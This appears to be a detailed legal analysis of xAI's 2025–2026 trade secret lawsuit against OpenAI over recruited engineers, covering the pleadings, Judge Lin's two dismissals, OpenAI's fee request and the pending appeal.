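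The same explanation doesn't fit Fraiture, who allegedly copied the code after accepting his offer. By then, OpenAI could withhold nothing from him except the start of the job. xAI also argued that the "substantial compensation" OpenAI offered both men had encouraged them to steal. High pay is weak evidence of a bribe in this field, since xAI says it had also offered each of them millions of dollars.

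### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI filed an answer and a motion to dismiss on October 2. It said that Chen's link led to a folder of recruiting documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload files to the folder or download files from it. Chen sent an updated link with the offer a few days later. OpenAI reproduced the emails in its answer and said that xAI, which had access to Li's email, already knew what the link was.

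This is a good reply because the emails and the folder's settings can be checked. It doesn't rule out that Chen or somebody else asked for the code in a message or a call, but it removes the most suspicious detail in xAI's account. Judge Lin couldn't simply accept OpenAI's version on a motion to dismiss, so OpenAI's motion pointed out that xAI had never alleged that Li sent the code to OpenAI's folder or that the folder could receive files.

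OpenAI also said that every new employee must agree not to bring in a former employer's confidential information, but such a rule proves little about what any one recruiter did. OpenAI's better argument was that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI before the suit what was missing, so that they could look for it, and had received no answer. xAI had also not sought a restraining order against OpenAI, although it had sought one against Li within days. A company that believed its code was on a rival's servers would normally want both the search and the order.

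In its answer, OpenAI also said that employees were leaving xAI because of its management and workload, and that xAI itself hires from competitors, since several of its founders came from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It accused xAI of suing in bad faith to frighten people out of changing jobs. Under the DTSA, a judge can order a plaintiff who sues in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees.

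### When OpenAI withdrew Li's offer

In its answer, OpenAI admitted that it had revoked Li's offer but gave no date or reason, so the answer does not establish whether it did so before or after the restraining order of September 2. The admission responds to a paragraph in which xAI had quoted or described a court order, presumably the restraining order. xAI therefore seems to have mentioned the order and the revoked offer together, which is consistent with the order having led to the revocation but doesn't prove it.

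Tishler has given two accounts on Beck Reed Riden's site of when OpenAI revoked Li's offer. In her post on OpenAI's October filings, she wrote that OpenAI revoked it "shortly" after Li accepted, and suggested that the company wanted no involvement once the allegations surfaced. In her post on the February ruling, she wrote that Judge Lin issued the order and OpenAI "then" revoked the offer.

The second version is complicated by xAI's August complaint, which said Li was due to start on August 19, two weeks before Judge Lin restrained him. If that date was right and he never started, something other than the judge's order kept him out at first. OpenAI may have postponed his start while he negotiated with xAI, or it may already have withdrawn the offer.

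### The amended complaint

xAI replaced its complaint in October, before Judge Lin could rule on OpenAI's motion. The new version ran to 34 pages with exhibits, among them the restraining order against Li. xAI appears to have dropped the interference claim, since Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) mentions only the DTSA and unfair competition claims. It also described its secrets in more detail, including how it lays out the cabling, power and cooling in its data centers.

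In Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, Tishler described much more serious allegations by xAI. According to her summary, xAI alleged that Li used OpenAI's network to access the accounts holding the code, that OpenAI found out during his onboarding and did nothing, and that it then built xAI's methods into its own systems for training models.

Tishler's October summary of xAI's allegations is unreliable. Li never started at OpenAI. He could have used its network as a visitor, but nobody else reports that he did. Judge Lin later wrote that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that its former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Tishler contradicted her October post in February, when she wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or incorporated them into its systems. xAI may have asserted these things in general terms without supporting facts,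 in which case Judge Lin was free to disregard them, or the October summary may be wrong. Reading the amended complaint would show what xAI alleged.

### How Judge Lin approached the claims

On January 30, 2026, four days before the hearing, Judge Lin told both sides that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit* (Atkins, 2026) reported that xAI's lawyers asked her at the hearing to consider the "whole gestalt" of the allegations, meaning everything xAI said about the employees taken together.

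That was a reasonable request, since several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. But a complaint has to make wrongdoing plausible, not just possible, and facts that fit an innocent explanation equally well don't do that. Nearly all of xAI's allegations were about what its employees had done. Adding another employee made it more likely that people were taking files from xAI, but did little to show whether OpenAI had asked them to.

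xAI also argued that it couldn't have evidence of encouragement before discovery. This is the hardest part of the rule for plaintiffs, because a company that did ask for stolen files would hold the proof itself. In Li's case the argument was weaker than it sounds. Since September 9, xAI had been free to seek evidence from OpenAI in its suit against him. There is no public account of whether it did so or what it received.

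Judge Lin dismissed the suit on February 24 in a 15-page order. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She rejected three arguments for holding OpenAI liable.

### Direct acquisition or use

The simplest theory was that OpenAI itself had obtained or used xAI's secrets. Li had allegedly uploaded a large quantity of source code outside xAI's control when he was about to receive an offer from OpenAI. But xAI had no facts showing that the code had gone further than his own accounts and laptop.

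xAI alleged only one occasion on which Li gave OpenAI something, a presentation on July 13. In its October motion, OpenAI argued that even if the presentation took place, xAI had not said which secrets were in it, who saw it or why that person should have known that Li had no right to share them. The last point matters most, because a company that receives a secret from someone else is liable only if it had reason to know of the wrongdoing. Interviewers often ask candidates about their work and can't always tell which details are confidential. xAI's claim that OpenAI was unsatisfied with the presentation didn't help its case either, since it suggests that OpenAI got little from it.

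Fraiture's case was closer, because he did go to work for OpenAI. His files apparently included a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed xAI's plans, product roadmap and commercial contracts, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). But xAI itself believed he had deleted the code before he joined OpenAI, while on garden leave (a notice period in which an employee is paid but doesn't work). In her tentative ruling, Judge Lin said inferring use from the copying alone would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

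### Inducement

xAI relied mainly on inducement, the theory that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts. Li was its best example. He had been in touch with Chen for at least a week, she allegedly messaged him about a link the day before the upload, and the offer came three days after it.

For the purposes of the motion, Judge Lin accepted these facts, the encrypted messages, and that several employees had taken information at around the same time. She held that "without more" these facts didn't make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts. Daily Journal quotes her as saying there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so".

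Each fact has an ordinary explanation. Recruiters contact candidates most often just before making an offer, which is also when an employee who means to take files has to act. A job seeker has good reason to use an app that his employer can't read. xAI needed facts that made its own explanation more than a guess, though the ordinary explanations don't show that OpenAI was innocent. A message from Chen asking Li to bring code would have been enough, and a statement that Li's job offer depended on what he brought might have been too.

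On pay, OpenAI cited *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino*, a 2020 ruling from the same district. In that case, an insurance brokerage alleged that a rival had given departing employees a financial incentive to take the brokerage's secrets. The judge dismissed the claim because the pay arrangements looked rational on their face and the employees "could well have taken the trade secrets" without the rival knowing. OpenAI added that xAI had not alleged that Li's or Fraiture's pay exceeded what they were worth without stolen code.

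A real drawback of the ruling is that a cautious company can benefit from theft as long as nobody puts a request in writing. But under a lower standard, a single dishonest hire would be enough to put the new employer through an expensive lawsuit, because almost every engineer who changes jobs talks to a recruiter shortly before leaving.

### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, xAI would not have had to prove that anyone in charge at OpenAI knew about the thefts. Li's conduct did not support this theory because he allegedly took the files while he worked for xAI, and he never worked for OpenAI.

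Fraiture did work at OpenAI, but according to xAI, he copied the code about a month before he started. Judge Lin held that OpenAI was not liable for what he did before joining unless he used the secrets in his new job, and xAI offered no facts suggesting that he had. According to Courthouse News Service, she reasoned that companies would otherwise risk liability whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from an earlier job.

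Two earlier cases show when a claim against a former employee's new company can proceed. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), an employee had allegedly conspired with a competitor's chief executive, downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and joined the competitor without returning anything. A judge in the same district dismissed the claim against the competitor because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that he took, used or disclosed the files after he started there. In *Flexport, Inc. v. Freightmate AI, Inc.*, decided in July 2025, Judge Lin let a similar claim proceed. As OpenAI described that case, the plaintiff alleged that the former employee still had the code and that his new company had launched a product with similar functions at "incredible" speed. xAI made neither kind of allegation about Fraiture.

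Judge Lin found that the facts about the other six employees were also not enough to support the misappropriation claim, individually or together. Two had kept xAI work chats on their personal devices and later shared the information with an unidentified third party. In October, OpenAI had offered a partial explanation for such chats, saying that xAI has staff use personal messaging apps for work and in some cases kept messaging people who had left. Another employee tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI, which comes closest to misconduct on the job. Judge Lin also dismissed the unfair competition claim because it depended on the alleged misappropriation.

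### Why a strong case against Li was not one against OpenAI

xAI's logs, the signed certificate and Li's alleged confession all concern what he did and what he knew. Even if xAI had a video of him uploading the files, it would still need a message, a transfer or a use of the code to connect OpenAI to them.

The paint company from earlier is in the same position. It can prove that its chemist emailed herself the formula, lied about it and had a job waiting at a rival. She may have taken the formula because the rival asked her to, but she may also have wanted to impress her new boss, protect herself against failing in the new job or keep a record of her best work. She is equally guilty whatever her reason, but the rival is liable for the taking only if it asked her to do it. Some of xAI's details even weaken the case against OpenAI. An engineer following a recruiter's instructions might have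 sent the files straight to the recruiter, while Li allegedly put them in his own accounts.

This doesn't give OpenAI permission to use anything Li took. After xAI publicly accused him on August 28, OpenAI had reason to know that files from him might be stolen, and it would have had trouble claiming ignorance if it had then accepted them. But xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI had accepted any.

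### Whether keeping Li out of OpenAI hurt xAI's case

Tishler argues on Beck Reed Riden's site that the restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI but also left xAI with no basis for saying that OpenAI had used what he took, because he never worked there. She grants that the order was probably necessary but warns that early success against an employee can undermine a later claim against the company that recruited him.

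She is right about the legal effect of his absence. If Li never worked at OpenAI, the company could not be vicariously liable for his conduct, and it became much less likely to use the files. Her claim that the order kept him out is less certain. OpenAI could have withdrawn the offer before September 2, and xAI's lawsuit gave it good reason to do so even without a court order.

Fraiture's example also suggests that xAI lost little because Li never started at OpenAI. Fraiture started there the day Judge Lin restrained Li, and the claim based on him still failed because xAI could not allege that he had used its trade secrets there. If Li had started, xAI would have needed to allege the same about him. His absence affected the other two theories much less, because Li could have sent OpenAI the code from home, and Chen could have asked him for it in July, whether or not he ever worked there.

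xAI also had no clearly better option. Letting Li start work with the code still in his accounts would have risked the secrets to improve a claim for damages. OpenAI could then have asked why xAI had not tried to stop him if the files were so valuable. The order may even have helped xAI against OpenAI, since it came with the expedited discovery that xAI later extended to third parties.

### Proving that stolen code shaped a model

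Judge Lin gave xAI until March 17 to correct its complaint but did not allow it to add new claims. In Tishler's reading, the complaint needed facts such as a recruiter's instruction to bring files, a job offer that depended on them, or signs of xAI's secrets in OpenAI's products or internal systems. xAI filed an amended complaint, which Judge Lin dismissed in June.

Signs in a product are the only one of these that an outsider could hope to find without help from OpenAI or its employees, and they are hard to find in an AI model. In ordinary software, copied code can produce recognizable behavior. In *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co.* (2015), the plaintiff alleged that a rival's program had the same odd bugs as its own, and the judge let the case continue. Users of ChatGPT see only its answers. The code that OpenAI used to train the model stays on the company's computers, and a better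 training method may show up only as a somewhat better model, which OpenAI could have achieved in many other ways. Tishler also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", the problem of explaining how a model works. That matters most for a stolen idea or dataset whose influence is spread through a model, and less for source code, because xAI's experts could compare the two companies' code files and the records of who added what, and when, without understanding the model. But xAI could get OpenAI's files only through discovery, which it could not reach against OpenAI in this suit without first making a plausible claim.

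## The second dismissal in June 2026 and the dispute over legal fees

After the first dismissal, Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to correct its complaint. xAI asked for six months instead, to look for more evidence against OpenAI. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees. Judge Lin denied the request on March 9, 2026, saying that xAI should have investigated properly before it sued, Bloomberg Law reported.

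Federal rules let lawyers make an allegation they don't yet have evidence for, provided they identify it as one and expect to find that evidence through further investigation or discovery. xAI could therefore sue before its case was complete, but its complaint had to be plausible when filed, and Judge Lin had just ruled that it wasn't. xAI had also had more opportunity to investigate than most plaintiffs get at that stage, because Lin had let it seek evidence from third parties in the Li case six months earlier.

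xAI might have preferred to withdraw the suit and file it again later, since the DTSA gives an owner three years to sue after discovering a misappropriation. But a plaintiff generally loses the right to withdraw a case on its own once the defendant has answered the complaint, and OpenAI had done that in October. xAI would have needed either OpenAI's agreement or Judge Lin's permission.

### The new complaint

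xAI filed its second amended complaint in March. The earlier versions had described eight employees and a hiring campaign. This one concentrated on how OpenAI recruited Li, and above all on a presentation he allegedly gave during the process, which xAI had earlier dated to July 13, 2025.

The change made sense after the February ruling, in which Judge Lin had found almost nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI conducted the interviews, and if Li revealed secrets in one, they also reached OpenAI's staff. xAI had never been able to say that about the files he allegedly uploaded on July 25. But xAI's best evidence, its security logs, covered those files and not what Li had told an interviewer 12 days earlier.

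xAI said that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, the model xAI released that July. As Stempel reported, it alleged that OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" at complex reasoning. It also said OpenAI was "lagging" in two areas Li understood. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. The other was post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

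Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) describes allegations that OpenAI asked Li about past projects and assessed where he would fit best. xAI argued that OpenAI used these ordinary steps to obtain confidential information.

xAI claimed that Li disclosed such information in the presentation. heise online's *AI secrets* mentions the first slide, so xAI apparently had at least part of the file, even though OpenAI had denied in October that the presentation took place. A slide deck could show what Li prepared, but not whether he presented it or what he said aloud. In a reply filed on April 21, OpenAI argued that the allegations about the presentation were speculative and implausible, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing of x.Ai's US trade secret* (2026). Press reports of the ruling don't identify any particular technique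 that Li supposedly revealed.

xAI's allegations about what OpenAI knew were mostly about OpenAI's own shortcomings. Those gave it a motive to want xAI's methods. They didn't show that the people listening to Li had reason to know he was revealing a secret. Judge Lin had pointed out this gap in January, in the tentative ruling reproduced by Mealey's (2026).

### Inducement and knowledge

Judge Lin dismissed the new complaint on June 15. She wrote that xAI was treating a question about a candidate's earlier work as if it were encouragement to divulge secrets. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as calling such questions "a routine part of the hiring process". She held that such questions, "without more", didn't support a plausible inference that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential.

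Nearly every employer asks what a candidate has worked on, so asking this doesn't show whether a company wants secrets or a capable engineer. The alleged motive adds little, because a company that has fallen behind in reinforcement learning has an obvious reason to hire an expert in it, and would ask him the same things if it cared only about his ability.

Judge Lin also warned, in a passage that Stempel quotes, that a ruling for xAI could make other employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". The concern is realistic in this industry, where engineers routinely move between direct competitors and have usually signed confidentiality agreements with the company they are leaving. To avoid the risk of a lawsuit, interviewers would have to hire people without asking about their previous work.

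The judge considered the possibility that Li had volunteered a secret without encouragement. According to Stempel, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed confidential information. Stanciuc reports that the judge thought the complaint described at most the "passive receipt" of information, which isn't misappropriation under the DTSA.

*Silvaco*, the California decision on possession, supports that idea. The court reasoned that to "acquire" a secret implies some effort to get it, so a company that receives one inadvertently hasn't acquired it in the legal sense. A company is in a much worse legal position if it accepts a secret knowing that someone stole it, or if it later uses what it heard after learning where it came from. xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI had done either.

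### An ordinary question and a request for a secret

The paint company's chemist might hear any of these questions when she interviews at the rival:

- "What did you work on in your last job, and which part of it was hardest?"
- "How did you get a coating to dry in ten minutes?"
- "Which resin did you use, and how much of it?"

She can answer the first question fully without revealing any secrets. She might say she spent two years on fast-drying coatings and that the hardest part was stopping them from cracking. The third question is a request for the formula, and an interviewer who knows the company keeps it secret has no innocent reason to ask. If she reveals the formula and the rival writes it down, her old employer has a good claim against both.

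The second question is the difficult one because she could answer it with general textbook chemistry or by reciting the formula. The rival's liability would depend on what the interviewer already knew, whether he pressed her for details, and what he did with her answer. Judge Lin treated OpenAI's alleged questions as the first kind, but xAI's argument works only if they were at least the second kind.

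Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district on July 10, 2026. According to Stanciuc, Apple claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, told Apple employees interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. OpenAI says it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Stanciuc calls the questions in the Apple and xAI cases almost identical, but Apple alleges a direct request for confidential material, and xAI had no comparable allegation.

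### xAI's best counterargument

xAI can argue that Judge Lin paid too little attention to who was asking and when. Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, four days before the alleged presentation. OpenAI trains competing models and guards its own methods closely. Its engineers would know that a rival's unpublished training techniques were confidential, particularly for a model that new. Because the DTSA covers people who have "reason to know" that they are receiving a secret improperly, xAI wouldn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI actually thought about it.

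Ninth Circuit decisions give this argument some support. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the court allowed plaintiffs to plead "on information and belief" when the defendant holds the facts, as OpenAI would hold its interviewers' notes. In *Starr v. Baca* (2011), it said that when each side offers a plausible explanation, the complaint survives. By that standard, OpenAI would have to show more than that its questions could have been innocent.

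But the same court wrote in *In re Century Aluminum* (2013) that a plaintiff needs more than facts consistent with both explanations, such as facts that tend to exclude the innocent one. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and lawyers regularly cite whichever one helps their client. Judge Lin's approach is closer to *Century Aluminum*. Her words "without more" suggest that an additional fact about the interview might have changed the result.

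xAI's argument also assumes that Li told the interviewers something secret. An expert can talk at length about reinforcement learning from published research and his own general skill, and OpenAI's engineers would have had no reason to object. If xAI had the slides, it could have pointed to a technique on one of them, explained why nobody outside xAI knew it and argued that any specialist would have recognized it as confidential. A complaint that did this would have given the "reason to know" argument much more force. The reports of the ruling describe nothing so specific.

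### Why xAI did not get another chance

Federal judges are supposed to allow corrected complaints freely, but they can refuse when a plaintiff has repeatedly failed to fix the same problem or when another attempt would be futile. The Ninth Circuit gives them particularly wide discretion once a plaintiff has had a chance to amend. Judge Lin relied on both grounds for refusal. Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026) quotes her that xAI "has failed to cure the deficiencies" in its earlier complaint. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit as US judge calls amending claims*, reports that she thought further amendment futile because xAI's claims lacked a substantial enough connection to OpenAI.

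By then, xAI had filed three versions of its complaint over about six months. The court had explained in February what was missing, and the request for a pause suggested that xAI didn't have those facts. A fourth version would probably have rearranged the facts it had already alleged. The decision is still harsh in one respect, because xAI lost its claim for good without seeing any internal OpenAI documents through discovery in that suit.

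The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means xAI can't bring the same claims against OpenAI again unless it wins on appeal. The dismissal would probably not protect OpenAI from a suit over something new, such as using xAI's code in a later product.

Judge Lin's June ruling did not clear Li. Heise online noted that a court would have to examine separately whether he took and betrayed trade secrets, and it described xAI's lawsuit against him and the FBI investigation as ongoing at the time.

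The presentation could help xAI more in that lawsuit than it did against OpenAI. If Li revealed confidential details in an interview, he broke his confidentiality agreement whether or not his listeners realized it. If the details were trade secrets, disclosing them could also be misappropriation. xAI did not mention a presentation in its August 2025 complaint against him, so it would have to ask Judge Lin for permission to add the allegation.

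### OpenAI's request for legal fees

On July 13, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of its attorneys' fees. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. The DTSA makes an exception when a plaintiff brings a misappropriation claim in bad faith, and it lets the winner prove bad faith through circumstantial evidence.

The Act doesn't define bad faith. Federal judges in California often borrow a two-part test from state trade secret cases such as *Gemini Aluminum v. California Custom Shapes* (2002). First, the claim must be objectively specious, meaning that it appeared to have merit but had no real support. Second, the plaintiff must have brought or continued it in subjective bad faith, for example because it knew the claim was baseless or wanted to harm a competitor. Because the test requires both, a company doesn't have to pay the other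 side's legal fees if it sincerely believed in a weak claim or sued out of spite over a real theft.

OpenAI argues that xAI sued in bad faith, to discourage employees from joining OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). OpenAI had already raised bad faith in its October 2025 answer, as the last of fourteen defenses, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary. Since then, OpenAI has won two dismissals, and Judge Lin has remarked that xAI tried to recast ordinary Silicon Valley hiring as a conspiracy, as Stanciuc reports.

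OpenAI's most useful evidence may be xAI's refused request for a six-month pause to investigate. xAI made the request five months after suing, which raises the question of what it knew when it sued. OpenAI had already cited the request in its April reply, saying xAI's reliance on speculation was "not surprising" after the request failed.

Such a claim succeeded in *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009). FLIR, a maker of infrared cameras, sued two former employees who planned to start a competing business. A California appeals court upheld an award of about $1.6 million in fees against FLIR. It agreed that FLIR had no evidence of misappropriation and had sued to keep the two from competing.

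xAI can distinguish that case easily enough. It has security logs, an alleged confession and a restraining order against Li, and Judge Lin herself wrote that it might have claims against a couple of former employees. It can also point out that she let it amend in February, which she needn't have done if she thought the suit hopeless. OpenAI's answer would be that all this concerns individual employees, whereas xAI chose to sue the company. But when a recruiter was messaging an engineer on an encrypted app the day before he allegedly copied source code, suspecting the recruiter's employer was reasonable, even though xAI couldn't turn the suspicion into a valid claim.

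OpenAI therefore has a better argument about the later part of the case. Judge Lin told xAI in February what its claim needed, and xAI responded by pointing to an interview question. Because the bad-faith test covers maintaining a claim as well as bringing one, she could limit a finding of bad faith to the period from March onward and award OpenAI its fees from that period.

Proving xAI's motive will be harder. OpenAI has publicly called the suit "yet another front" in a campaign of harassment by Musk, and on May 18 a jury rejected his $150 billion suit over OpenAI's founding mission. But jurors found that he had filed that claim too late, so their verdict doesn't show whether xAI believed its trade secrets claims. Internal xAI messages about the purpose of the trade secrets suit would help OpenAI more, but it may not have any because the case ended before the two sides exchanged much evidence.

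Even if Judge Lin found bad faith, she would award only a reasonable amount, usually the hours the work should have taken multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. She could also postpone ruling on the request until the appeal is over. No ruling has been publicly reported as of early December 2026.

### The appeal

xAI filed its notice of appeal on the same day as OpenAI's fee request, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Its opening brief followed in August. According to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), xAI argues that Judge Lin misapplied the DTSA and improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees. It says her decision sets "an impossibly high bar" for trade secret complaints and gives wrongdoers "a roadmap" for avoiding liability.

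The roadmap argument has some force, because an employer that wanted a rival's methods could read Judge Lin's order, train its interviewers to ask only general questions, and wait for nervous candidates to reveal too much.

The Ninth Circuit will not defer to Judge Lin on whether the complaint was plausible. This helps xAI, since a panel that prefers *Starr* to *Century Aluminum* could reach a different result from the same facts. xAI's brief again describes a coordinated campaign to poach engineers, but the judges will review the March 2026 complaint, because an amended complaint replaces earlier ones. If xAI dropped allegations about other employees when it narrowed the case to Li, it will have trouble relying on them now.

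No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. If the Ninth Circuit reverses the dismissal, the suit will return to Judge Lin, and xAI could finally use it to seek discovery from OpenAI. OpenAI would also lose its basis for claiming fees as the winning side, at least until the case ended again.
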